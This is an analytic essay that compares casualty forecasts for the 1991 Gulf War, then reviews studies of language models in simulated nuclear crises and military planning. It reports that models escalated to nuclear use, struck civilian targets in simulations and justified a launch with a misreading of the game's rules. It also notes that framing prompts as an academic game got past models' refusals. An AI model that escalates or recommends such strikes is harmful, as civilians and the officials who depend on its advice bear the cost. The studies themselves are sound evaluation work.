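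Joshua Epstein used his own combat model, which he had defended in the dispute over the NATO balance. *Computer Models Leave U.S. Leaders Sure of Victory* (Jacky, 1990) summarized a newspaper account of the scores behind it. The Army added up weapon scores much as the theater models did, using weights chosen by experienced commanders, and counted an American armored division as one unit. On this scale the coalition had 17.6 units and Iraq 17, but only 2.3 of Iraq's faced the main attack. Before the war, Barry Posen objected that such models understated the American advantage because they left out training, supply and command.

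Trevor Dupuy, a historian and retired colonel, based his model on losses in past battles. The Dupuy Institute's *Forecasting the 1990-1991 Gulf War* (2016) lists his five scenarios, which ranged from bombing alone to a frontal assault he called Bulldozer. In another, called Siege, the coalition would bomb for longer and raid Iraq's borders before attacking on the ground. He expected his figures to be accurate to within 50 percent.

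Other forecasters used simpler reasoning. Posen took loss rates from Normandy in 1944 and from Israel's wars of 1967 and 1973. In *The Military Option*, Aspin (1991) drew on hearings he had held as chairman of the House Armed Services Committee. He described three possible outcomes and judged how likely each was. In *Will Iraq Fight or Fold Its Tent?*, Mearsheimer (1991) compared the two armies' training, weapons and positions without a formula.

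| Forecast | Method | War it assumed | Killed | Total casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, September 1990 | Computer models | Probably a frontal attack | Not given | 20,000–30,000 |
| Posen, November 1990 | Past loss rates | Frontal attack, about 20 days | 1,000 in the low case | 4,000–10,000 |
| Central Command, December 1990 | Not stated | Probably the flank attack | 7,000 | 20,000 |
| Epstein, December 1990 | Combat model | Ground attack, 15–21 days | 1,049–4,136 | 3,344–16,059 |
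| Dupuy, January 1991 | Historical model | Bulldozer | 1,858–2,068 | 10,190–11,290 |
| Dupuy, January 1991 | Historical model | Siege | 564–1,339 | 2,422–6,809 |
| Aspin, January 1991 | Judgment after hearings | Long bombing, Kuwait retaken within a month | About 500–1,000 | 3,000–5,000 |
| Mearsheimer, January and February 1991 | Qualitative comparison | Ground war of a week or less | Under 1,000 | Not given |
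| **Recorded losses** | | 38 days of bombing, four-day ground war | **148** | **615** |

Some of these forecasts describe wars that never took place. Low losses in a flank attack can't refute a forecast about a frontal assault, or the prediction by the Center for Defense Information, a group critical of the Pentagon, that 10,000 Americans would die in a drive to Baghdad. For the same reason, Dupuy's forecast of 380 to 630 casualties from bombing alone can't count as a success. The range includes the actual figure of 615, but his scenario had no ground war.

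Dupuy's Siege scenario is the fairest test of his forecasts, and its lowest estimates were nearly four times too high for both deaths and total casualties. Central Command's December forecast was about 47 times too high for deaths and 33 times too high for total casualties.

Confusing deaths with casualties can make a forecast look even worse. Dupuy (1991) reviewed his own record in *Accuracy of Pre-Kuwait War Forecasts* and gave the Pentagon's figure of 20,000 to 30,000 as deaths. The military analyst Biddle (1996) wrote in *Victory Misunderstood* that some official projections were reportedly off by a factor of more than 200. That factor may reflect the same confusion, since 30,000 is about 203 times the 148 deaths but only 49 times the 615 casualties.

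Mearsheimer's forecast was the best, although "under 1,000" would also have been correct with 10 deaths or 900. He was right that the Iraqis would do badly in mobile tank battles, but he expected the only large battle to be a breakthrough on the Kuwaiti border, with Iraq's elite Republican Guard staying out of it. Instead, the heaviest fighting came when the main American force attacked the Guard.

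At least one forecaster was trying to influence strategy rather than to be accurate. Edward Luttwak, a strategist who had told the Senate that thousands would die in a ground invasion, explained afterwards that he had wanted the military to rely on air power. The Seattle Times' *Prophets And Losses* (1991) quotes him as saying that advocates "only make forecasts when they are conducive to your advocacy." The accuracy of his prediction is therefore a poor measure of how well he understood the war.

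### Dupuy's historical standard

In October 1990 Dupuy told a conference on validation that nobody should trust a combat model until it had reproduced the results of many historical battles. *Military History and Validation of Combat Models* (Dupuy, 1990) gave three rules of thumb. A model should predict the winner about four times out of five. Over five battles, the average losses and average rate of advance it predicts should each be within a factor of 1.5 of the historical average.

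He admitted that historical records were incomplete and biased, but thought field trials were worse because nobody in them is afraid of dying. The British analyst David Rowland had compared trials with more than 100 small battles. Defenders' rifle fire almost always stopped an attack in the trials, but real attacks often succeeded. Rowland found that soldiers performed seven to ten times worse under real fire than in the trials.

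Dupuy's cautionary example was ATLAS, the model that had inherited the Army's doubtful rates of advance. Analysts at NATO's military headquarters once used it to simulate the German invasion of Western Europe in May 1940, in which Germany defeated France in six weeks. In the simulation, the Allies, who had more and better tanks, advanced to the Rhine. When the analysts adjusted the model, the Allies reached Berlin, and the analysts decided that 1940 was too long ago to be a useful test.

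Dupuy's standard would have revealed that failure. But it uses averages to assess losses and advances, and averages can hide errors that cancel out, as the IUA model's total did at Hunter Liggett.

The Gulf War was a new case for Dupuy's model, and the model failed when judged by his own margin of error. Even the bottom of the margin for Siege, 1,451 casualties, was more than twice the actual number. He expected the whole war to last 30 to 42 days, and it lasted about 42, but he had allowed 10 to 14 days for the ground war, so his errors about the bombing and the ground fighting partly cancelled out. To his credit, he had warned that the Pentagon's models gave casualty rates far too high, and he said before the ground attack that his own estimates were probably too high as well.

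Some of the error in Dupuy's forecast came from his inputs. He had assumed 480,000 Iraqi troops, based on public sources. A later Air Force study put the number at 336,000 in January, and at 200,000 to 220,000 after desertions and bombing. Dupuy also concluded that he had underestimated the bombing, the effect of surprise and the coalition's superior fighting ability.

Dupuy then recalculated the ground war with new assumptions and got 79 killed and 417 wounded. He estimated the actual losses at 95 killed and 368 wounded, so the new total was about 7 percent too high. He reported 17 percent because he had added 95 and 368 incorrectly. The match is weak evidence, because he chose the changes after he knew the outcome. A rerun that corrected only the troop numbers and the plan of attack would have shown whether the inputs or the method was at fault, but Dupuy also changed his rating of Iraqi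 fighting ability, using a value from his work on the 1973 war. That value had some independent basis, but he had not chosen it before the fighting.

### Why the losses were so low

Epstein blamed his inputs, saying that the Iraqis had not resisted and that "if war doesn't happen, the model doesn't apply." This is a reasonable limit for a model of combat, but stating it in December, with an estimate of how likely the Iraqis were to give up, would have been more useful. Government Executive's *Pentagon war game simulations grow more complex* (2001) describes a similar gap in the military's programs, which could calculate whether a stealth aircraft would evade radar but not whether soldiers would surrender. Some American units advanced too cautiously because they had trained against simulated enemies that always fought to the death.

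The most common explanation for the low losses was technology, especially air power, guided weapons and tanks whose crews could see through dust and darkness. The main rival explanation was Iraqi weakness. Mueller argued in *The Perfect Enemy* (1995) that the Iraqi army had barely fought.

Biddle thought neither the coalition's technology nor Iraqi weakness was enough to explain the coalition's low losses. It lost 240 of its 795,000 troops, less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in 1967. Bombing had left about 2,000 Iraqi tanks intact, and by his estimate at least 600 of them fought back. The US Marines, most of whom had 1960s tanks, lost fewer tanks than the Army did with its newest ones. Several earlier armies had been just as outclassed as Iraq's but had inflicted far heavier losses.

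His own explanation was that technology and skill multiplied each other's effects. Mistakes were much more dangerous against advanced weapons, and the Iraqis made many. They piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them in, which showed the Americans where to aim and did not stop a modern shell. Their outposts failed to warn the main force of an attack. Many crews had left their tanks to shelter from bombing, so they were not ready when American tanks arrived.

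### Refighting the battle of 73 Easting

Biddle tested this idea on the Battle of 73 Easting. On February 26, 1991, an American cavalry unit attacked a Republican Guard brigade in a sandstorm. Captain H. R. McMaster, whose later history of the Vietnam War includes an often-cited account of the SIGMA games, led 9 tanks and 12 other armored vehicles that destroyed 69 Iraqi armored vehicles in about 40 minutes. Iraqi fire destroyed one American vehicle in the whole battle.

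Researchers surveyed the battlefield, interviewed the participants and built a minute-by-minute computer reconstruction. They showed it to the soldiers and corrected it where the evidence conflicted. *73 Easting*, a conference volume edited by Orlansky and Thorpe, describes the reconstruction as the most detailed record of any battle up to that time. Biddle then used reruns of the battle that changed a few conditions at a time. These were run in JANUS, the combat simulation that Hodges's colleague had defended.

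| American advantages | Iraqi mistakes | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal sights, control of the air | Poor positions, no warning | 2 |
| Thermal sights, control of the air | No warning | 5 |
| Thermal sights, control of the air | Poor positions | About 2 |
| Thermal sights, control of the air | Neither | Almost 50 |
| Control of the air only | Poor positions | 39 |
| Control of the air only | Poor positions, no warning | 16 |
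| Neither | Poor positions, no warning | 40 |

The first four rows show what Biddle meant by an interaction. Correcting only the Iraqi positions raises American losses from 2 vehicles to 5, and correcting only the warning leaves them at about 2. If the two effects were additive, correcting both would raise losses to about 5. In the simulation with both corrected, the Americans lost almost 50 of their 68 vehicles. In another run, the Iraqis made both mistakes but the American formation was strung out, and the Americans lost more than 25 vehicles.

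The simulation closely matched the real battle when Biddle used the real conditions, but nobody can check the runs with changed conditions against events. JANUS also gives every crew American-level skill by default. As Biddle acknowledged, the "almost 50" figure therefore describes Iraqis who fought as well as Americans, not the actual Guard with deeper positions and a working radio. When the Army ran its own version with better Iraqi positions, American losses were much lower because the simulated Iraqi tanks kept their turrets exposed instead of hiding completely until they had a target.

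Biddle (1997), in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, answered several critics, including Daryl Press, who argued that either skill or technology alone would have produced a rout. Press pointed to a battle at Burqan, where Marines with older equipment beat an Iraqi attack. Biddle replied that the Marines had been defending, which is easier than attacking prepared positions. Press also cited a battle at Wadi Al Batin, where he thought American armor had made Iraqi skill irrelevant. Biddle answered that at least 76 Iraqi tanks there had scored no more than 11 hits, yet Iraqi fire destroyed four of the best American tanks.

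Biddle's case against the single-cause explanations is strong because it rests mainly on what happened in battle. To support his own explanation, he needed an example of skilled defenders facing advanced weapons, and the war did not include one. He cited the simulation and also exercises in California, in which American units usually lost to a skilled mock enemy with simulated Soviet tanks. Rowland's findings are a reason to be careful with the exercise results, since exercises leave out fear.

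If Biddle was right, analysts could not have fixed their models by dividing every forecast by ten. He believed that losses against an army with Western skills would probably have matched or exceeded the prewar forecasts. A correction based on the war with Iraq could therefore lead to a disastrous underestimate of losses in a later war against a more skilled army.

### What one war can show

A single result is also poor evidence about a probabilistic forecast. A sound model might give a 10 percent probability to fewer than 1,000 casualties, and that outcome would still sometimes happen. Aspin called the chance of a rapid victory "high" and the risk of a bloody campaign "small". The war was consistent with both judgments, although his casualty range for a rapid victory was too high.

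A bad forecasting method can succeed by luck. If ten independent forecasters each have a one in ten chance of being right, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. The 1991 forecasts were not independent. Many analysts relied on the same earlier wars and the same inflated estimates of the Iraqi army, so their agreement that losses would be high may have partly reflected shared errors.

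A series of scored forecasts would help to separate luck from skill. Suppose Dupuy's 50 percent margin should contain the result four times out of five. One miss would then be unremarkable, but the chance of three misses in three unrelated wars would be 0.2³, or less than 1 percent. A series would also show whether a method usually errs in the same direction. Before the fighting began, forecasters would have to record the scenario, the kind of losses they were counting and their confidence.

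Dupuy had the beginnings of such a series. Witnesses told Aspin's committee that his casualty forecasts for the 1989 invasion of Panama had been extremely accurate, and the Dupuy Institute made another forecast for the American deployment to Bosnia in 1995. The institute later reported that the Pentagon had made only modest efforts since 1991 to understand combat losses, and that the US Army had neither an approved tool nor a formal method for estimating casualties.

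## Language models as players in simulated nuclear crises

The Gulf War gave forecasters one real result to compare with their figures, but no two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war, so researchers must use games to study how language models would handle a nuclear crisis. The models play the role that Ivan and Sam, RAND's automated Soviet and American leaders, had in the 1980s, but nobody writes rules for the models' decisions.

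These games raise three questions that are easy to confuse: whether models escalate, whether they behave as human leaders would, and whether they give good advice. Most of the experiments test only the first.

### From the first experiments to Payne's tournament

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, simulated eight nations for 14 days. In each run, one language model played all eight, choosing each day from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. All five models escalated in some form, often suddenly and in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. Rivera and colleagues thought this fit Emery's history of RAND's Cold War Games, which they took to show that computer models escalate more than people do, although people played both of the games Emery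 reconstructed.

Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues had language models and national-security experts play the same game, which simulated a crisis between the United States and China and had no nuclear options. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed with the scenario.

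Kenneth Payne of King's College London then studied longer crises with newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He ran 21 games, totaling 329 turns, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself. The players led two fictional nuclear powers, Alpha and Beta, that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha had more warheads, and Beta had the larger army.

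On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They had 30 options: eight concessions, a return to the starting positions, 11 diplomatic or conventional moves and ten nuclear ones. Each option had a value, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for an all-out nuclear attack, but the models saw only verbal descriptions. To simulate accidents, the program sometimes replaced a nuclear-level move with a more extreme one.

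Payne counted battlefield nuclear use in 95 percent of the games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76 percent. An all-out attack occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases an accident escalated a lesser move by GPT-5.2 into one. When a model used nuclear weapons, its opponent backed down on the next turn in only four of 28 cases. No model chose any of the eight available concessions.

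For the 95 percent figure, Payne counts every move valued at 450 or more as nuclear use, but two of those moves, at 850 and 950, are only threats. He mentions three such threats made before either side had used a weapon, so up to three of the 20 games he counted may have involved no strike. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applied the same percentage to nuclear threats.

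The figure also counts games rather than moves. Of roughly 658 moves, Payne lists 28 at 450 or above that were followed by another turn. The final turns could add at most 42 more, so such moves made up about 4 to 11 percent of the total. Even a low rate per move produces a high rate per game. If each of two players had a 2 percent chance of using a nuclear weapon on every turn, the chance of at least one use in 20 turns would be 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55 percent.

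Jensen and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, instead counted single answers. They gave eight models 151 scenarios on nuclear policy, half of them about escalation, and collected about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, a model advised a named nuclear-armed state by choosing one of five options. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers and nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent.

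### What Payne's game rewarded

After each turn, Payne's program gave territory to the side whose move had the higher value, in proportion to the difference between the two values. A lead of five points won the game. Fighting wore down both armies, but civilian deaths did not affect the score.

One rule made nuclear use especially rewarding. Suppose Alpha threatens Beta's cities, a move valued at 850, while Beta launches a major conventional offensive, valued at 80. If neither side has used a nuclear weapon, the program counts Alpha's threat as only 350, so the gap is 270. If either side has used one, the threat counts in full, so the gap is 770, nearly three times as large. Payne included the rule to preserve the distinction between threatening to use nuclear weapons and using them, but it gave a player who wanted its threats to count in full a reason to use one.

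Concessions had the lowest values on the menu, so a player who made one would lose ground to any opponent who did not. Payne found it "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming" that the models never conceded anything, but the scoring makes this much less puzzling. Although the values were hidden from the models, they could see how territory changed after each turn, and GPT-5.2 once described territory as "the only victory metric".

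The rules also determined how games could end. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article from the British defense institute RUSI, describes AI simulations in which stalemates, pauses and bargaining were the most common outcomes. But every game in Payne's tournament had a winner, because the balance of territory decided any game that nobody had won outright.

In scenarios without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models and rarely reached the range that Payne counts as nuclear use. With a deadline, it reached that range in all eight of its games and won six. Payne attributes the change mainly to time pressure, but the deadline scenarios also had more alarming stories. In one, players were warned of an imminent nuclear attack and told that whoever struck first would probably survive. In another, they were told that when the alternative was national annihilation,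 "all options must be considered".

Payne acknowledges that he could not fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the stories. But he reports that GPT-5.2 held back in earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario, when the program did not enforce the deadline, which supports his explanation. Running every scenario with and without a deadline would be a better test.

### Prompts, temperature and missing options

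In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) asked whether ordinary users could reduce escalation. They rebuilt the game of Rivera and colleagues with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and ran each version ten times. They scored escalation from −2 for actions such as starting peace talks up to 60 for nuclear escalation.

The average score was 6.37 with the original prompt. Instructing the model to write down its thoughts on de-escalation before acting reduced the score by 57 percent, to 2.76. Asking for thoughts on balancing objectives and risks reduced it by 28 percent, and adding a 50-word summary of research on escalation reduced it by only 8 percent.

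Elbaum and Panter also lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. Reducing it from 1 to 0.01 cut the average score by 48 percent. A simplified example shows why this might happen. Suppose a single word decides between talks and an attack. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the two probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. If the probability of an attack starts at 10 percent, it falls to 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.81), or about 1 percent. But if it starts at 60 percent, it rises to 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.16), or about 69 percent. A lower temperature makes a model more consistent, so it reduces escalation only if escalation was already the less likely choice.

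Elbaum and Panter concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security were premature. Their results show that a user can easily change how much a model escalates, but a user who prefers aggressive options could presumably make it escalate more. They also acknowledged that they did not measure whether the nations achieved their goals. A model that recommended doing nothing would score well even if the country needed to defend itself.

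Jensen and colleagues asked models each question five times, shuffling the order of the options, and all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. For 24 percent of these prompts, a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. An official who asked once could therefore get a recommendation that the same model would contradict if asked again. The country being advised also affected the answers. Models chose nuclear threats or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and in 10 percent when advising the United States, which may reflect real differences in nuclear doctrine rather than bias. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike had less effect, raising the rate by at most 8 percentage points.

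The answer options left out responses that models would otherwise have given. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 19 percent of the escalation answers. In arms control, where the only original options were to cooperate or refuse, they chose it in 14 of 24 answers and proposed conditional cooperation each time. Adding this option could change a refusal into an offer to negotiate, much as a slightly larger army could turn victory into defeat in some combat models.

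### The same decision in four languages

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models the same decision in English, Japanese, French and Brazilian Portuguese. Each model advised Alpha, which was competing with Beta for a fictional resource and was the only side with nuclear weapons. Touchent wrote the first nine rounds in advance, so each model chose only the last move, on a scale from 0 (pass) to 10 (nuclear launch). A launch would destroy Beta and win the game with no risk of retaliation. In the prompt, Touchent told the model that Alpha's leaders expected to win, but did not mention civilians or ethics.

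In three versions of the game, Alpha was losing with 10 percent of the resource to its opponent's 55, tied at 30 percent each, or winning with 55 percent to 10. Touchent ran every combination of model, language and version 30 times. The table shows how often five of the models launched, in percent.

| Model | Losing: English | Losing: Japanese | Tied: English | Tied: Japanese | Winning: English | Winning: Japanese |
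|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90 | 43 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97 | 90 | 93 | 17 | 40 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 0 | 33 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 53 | 13 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 100 | 97 |

The other four models launched in at least 79 percent of runs in both languages. Switching from English did not always reduce launches. When Alpha was winning, Gemini Pro launched in 53 percent of English runs but in all French and Portuguese runs.

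Touchent then varied the language of the prompt and the language of the model's written reasoning separately, using Claude Sonnet and the version in which Alpha was winning. With an English prompt, Sonnet launched in 93 percent of runs when told to reason in English and in 37 percent when told to reason in Japanese. With a Japanese prompt, the rates were 80 and 7 percent. The language of the reasoning therefore mattered more than the language of the prompt. Claude Opus had translated the prompts, but a poor translation can't explain the drop from 93 to 37 percent, because the scenario was in English both times.

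Adding an instruction to reason in English to the ordinary English prompt raised the share of runs in which Sonnet launched from 40 to 93 percent, even with the facts, rules and language unchanged.

In Japanese, the Claude models more often mentioned moral duty and civilian deaths. Even in English, when Alpha was winning, Sonnet launched in only one of the 13 runs where its reasoning contained such words, but in 11 of the 17 where its reasoning did not. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons gives more weight to the victims. This is plausible but hard to check without access to the training text. The English results do not show that the moral words caused the restraint, since the model produced its reasoning and its decision together.

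Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. The launch rates therefore come from models that had a reason to treat the strike as fictional, and the same models might refuse a real official.

### The dispute over the source of escalation

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who both study nuclear war games, blame the training text. They point out that the best-known works on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and that few authors have written about how to accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on it, and usually express their doubts only in private meetings, so a model trained on public writing would learn the threats but not the doubts.

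In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) suggest that AI players may escalate because of the goals they are given in the game. Both work at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. They had AI players lead two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, in a border crisis. The players could write any move instead of choosing from a menu.

At first the players also set their own goals, and they carried out some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new battlefield nuclear weapons, and the players avoided even the demonstrations. Finally, League and Dawson gave Red the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

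League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they can't tell which difference from Payne's game mattered, the goals or the free choice of moves. But their players could choose moves freely in every version, so that freedom can't explain why only the final version led to nuclear use. The new objective is the most likely explanation, though with so few runs the result could be due to chance.

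GPT-5.2 took part in three of the experiments, and its results show how much the game matters.

| Experiment | Task | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Choose one of five options for a named country | Answers recommending nuclear use | Under 2% |
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a country for up to 40 turns | Games with a move at 450 or above | 17% |
| Payne, deadline | Lead a country for up to 12 to 20 turns | Games with a move at 450 or above | 100% |
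| Touchent, in English | Make the last move against a country that can't retaliate | Runs ending in a launch | 100% |

Differences in measurement can't explain the whole range, because Jensen's and Touchent's figures both describe single decisions. Training text alone can't explain it either, since the model was the same. Touchent's scenarios told the model to win and Jensen's did not, which fits League and Dawson's explanation.

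But escalation seems to depend on the model's training as well as the game's goals, so they go too far when they suggest that it depends on the game's objectives and "not model disposition". In Touchent's tied game, Claude Opus never launched in English and GPT-5.2 always did, although both had the same rules and instruction to win. Payne suspects that training on human ratings taught GPT-5.2 a restraint that a deadline could overcome. Elbaum and Panter note that the most escalatory model in the 2024 study was the only one without such training, which is consistent with his view.

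League and Dawson propose an experiment that could separate some of these causes. It would use one fixed version of a model in one scenario and vary whether the players choose from a menu and whether the game gives them a goal. They estimate that a few hundred runs would be enough.

A fixed version matters because developers replace their models quickly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released successors to all their models in these experiments, and the five models from the 2024 study are now several generations old. Payne expected his models to be replaced soon and wanted others to test whether the patterns lasted. Until someone repeats the games with current models, the percentages describe only the models tested.

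### Reasoning, role-play and recall

Payne believes his games revealed real strategic reasoning. The models wrote about 780,000 words explaining their moves, and each had to make a forecast before choosing an action. They also played differently from one another when given the same briefings, and each model kept its style whichever country it led. He argues that if the models had only been imitating the Cold War, they would all have managed the crises cautiously.

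The models' forecasts are his best evidence because he could check them against what happened. Claude's forecasts were within 50 points of the opponent's move 66 percent of the time. But that margin is easy to meet at the lower end of the scale, where a forecast of 60 would count as accurate for ten of the 11 diplomatic and conventional options, from recalling an ambassador to all-out conventional war. The differences in style show that the models had different tendencies, which does not require reasoning.

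Some of the apparent reasoning came from the prompts. Payne quotes Gemini describing its "intuitive with bravado" style as a tool, and compares this to Schelling's idea that seeming irrational can be an advantage. But the phrase appears word for word in the profile Payne wrote for Beta's leader. He also found that models always mentioned a closing window of opportunity in the scenarios about a rising power, which he counts as strong support for a theory of why such powers take risks. But Claude wrote that "the scenario explicitly states this opportunity may not come again", so this idea also came from the prompt.

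Models can also repeat history instead of responding to the game. League and Dawson ran a set of Napoleonic war games in which France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier. A model that does this in a future crisis would give advice suited to some other conflict, and its explanation might still sound convincing.

### Comparisons with people

Payne's models used nuclear weapons far more readily than real leaders have since 1945. He suggests the models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. But the people who played the RAND mathematicians' game in the 1950s also used hydrogen bombs freely, so an abstract game may remove that fear from humans too. To separate the effect of the machine from the effect of the game, researchers would need experienced officials to play under Payne's rules.

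Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, compared models with people more directly, though not in a nuclear crisis. They gave six models four exercises that groups of graduate students had already played, on subjects such as Taiwan and the Arctic. In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students in 25 to 54 percent of cases. Only three of the exercises had a second round, in which agreement fell to between 16 and 33 percent. Each decision had three to six options, so random guessing would have matched the students about 17 to 33 percent of the time.

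The models therefore became poor stand-ins for these students as the crises developed. This result does not show how well the models would imitate a president, and the study does not report how often two groups of students would have agreed.

Panda and Reddie think we can learn about language models from games without people, but not about how human leaders would fight a nuclear war. League and Dawson largely agree, but they argue that the models' behavior is worth studying in its own right if officials will rely on the models' advice.

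### The quality of the advice

None of these experiments shows whether following a model's advice would have led to a good result in a real crisis. Jensen and colleagues say their scenarios have no correct answers. Some advice can still be checked against a known rule, such as the ban on attacking civilian targets in the laws of war. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, applied this rule to 90 simulated crises. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 all chose to strike civilian targets, with Llama averaging 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90.

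Touchent's game allows a similar check because its rules are complete. A side gained ground only by choosing a higher level than its opponent, and Beta could not go above 8. When Alpha was winning, it could therefore guarantee victory by choosing 8, full-scale conventional war. In one English run, Claude Sonnet instead recommended a nuclear launch because it "eliminates all uncertainty". Level 8 already made victory certain, so the model's reason for destroying a country was based on a mistake about the rules.

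Winning a game is also a poor measure of advice if the score leaves out what a government cares about. In the one game that GPT-5.2 played against itself, neither side escalated beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. After 40 turns, the balance of territory was less than half a point from even. Payne calls this "mutual passivity", but many officials would prefer it to any of the other 20 games, all of which reached what he counts as nuclear use.

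## Language models in military planning

By late 2026 armed forces were using language models in real operations, mostly for jobs such as summarizing documents, supporting targeting, drafting plans and running war games. These jobs are narrower than leading a country through a nuclear crisis, and success at them is a poor guide to how well a model would recommend strategy. An officer can check a summary against the document in a few minutes, but a government may never learn whether a different strategy would have worked better.

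### From summaries to target lists

Summarizing is the least disputed use. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, asked Microsoft's Copilot about its possible military uses and had it summarize a handbook and a mission report. Copilot summarized both well, and they concluded that summarizing and writing text were the abilities armed forces could apply most directly. But when they repeated one conversation on another day, Copilot's suggestions changed for no apparent reason. Copilot then ran on a 2023 model that is long out of date, though Jensen and colleagues found similar inconsistency in newer models' answers about nuclear crises.

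The best-known use in combat was in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran in early 2026. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, cite a Washington Post report that US Central Command used Claude to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The command used Claude through the Maven Smart System, a platform made by the software company Palantir.

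About 1,000 targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Reviewing each for ten minutes would have taken about 167 hours, which seven officers working around the clock could manage in a day. The speed alone therefore doesn't prove that people approved the list without reading it. But ten minutes may be too short to discover that the intelligence behind a target is wrong. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) makes a related argument using a CNN report from September about AI, false intelligence and a Chinese ship. Requiring a person to approve a decision offers little protection if everything they see contains the same error.

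NATO has its own version of Maven. According to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026), the alliance declared it fully operational in August 2026 after testing it across its operational headquarters.

The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has a project called Thunderforge for drafting plans at the American commands for the Pacific and Europe. Scale AI's advertisement *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* presents results from that project and promises to cut planning time by 36 percent. The figure comes from the seller and measures speed rather than the quality of the plans. The Air Force also wants to use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Tucker (2026) reports in *Will airmen trust AI?* that the service will need new doctrine, training and permissions before its people are comfortable with them.

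War gamers are also turning to AI. In October 2026, *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?* (Wargaming Weekly, 2026) listed the Naval War College's first conference on AI in war gaming and a Marine Corps tournament between people and AI. On November 30, a senior Air Force official predicted that AI would transform military war games (Losey, 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*).

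These examples concern targets, plans and games. In none of them did a government ask a language model whether to fight or how to end a war. But a model that prioritizes targets may still be giving strategic advice that nobody asked for. Ranking power stations above missile launchers, for example, implies a theory about what will make an enemy give in, and the SIGMA games had cast doubt on one such theory.

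### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has published unusually specific comparisons between software and human staffs from a series of war games called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Collins (2026), in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*, reports that a combat training squadron and the team developing the service's battle management system ran the series in 2025.

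The first round tested digital aids for a command staff, and Breaking Defense reported its results from an Air Force press release. In the second and third rounds, software and people produced courses of action, which are alternative plans for a military problem. A plan might specify which aircraft to send, by what route and with how much fuel. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* covers the second round, and a later Air Force article covers the third.

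| Round | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| First DASH | Staff with AI tools decided seven times as fast | Three times as many valid solutions |
| DASH-2 | Software made recommendations in under ten seconds | Accuracy "on par" with people; about 70 percent valid in one case |
| DASH-3 | Software took under a minute, people about 19 minutes | 97 percent valid for the best software, 48 percent for people |

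After DASH-2, Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the software had produced plans about 400 times as fast as human staff. He added that not all of the plans would work and that people would have to check them "for the foreseeable future" (Breaking Defense, 2025). TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasted his caution with a press release from a few days earlier, in which a colonel said DASH-2 had proved that human-machine teaming was "no longer theoretical".

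The general's warning matters more as the software gets faster. In DASH-2, two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. An officer who spent one minute on each solution would need more than 100 hours to check one company's output, and if 70 percent were valid, more than 1,800 would be unworkable. A staff would look only at the few plans that the software ranked highest. The quality of the ranking would then matter more than the number of plans, and a validity rate does not measure it.

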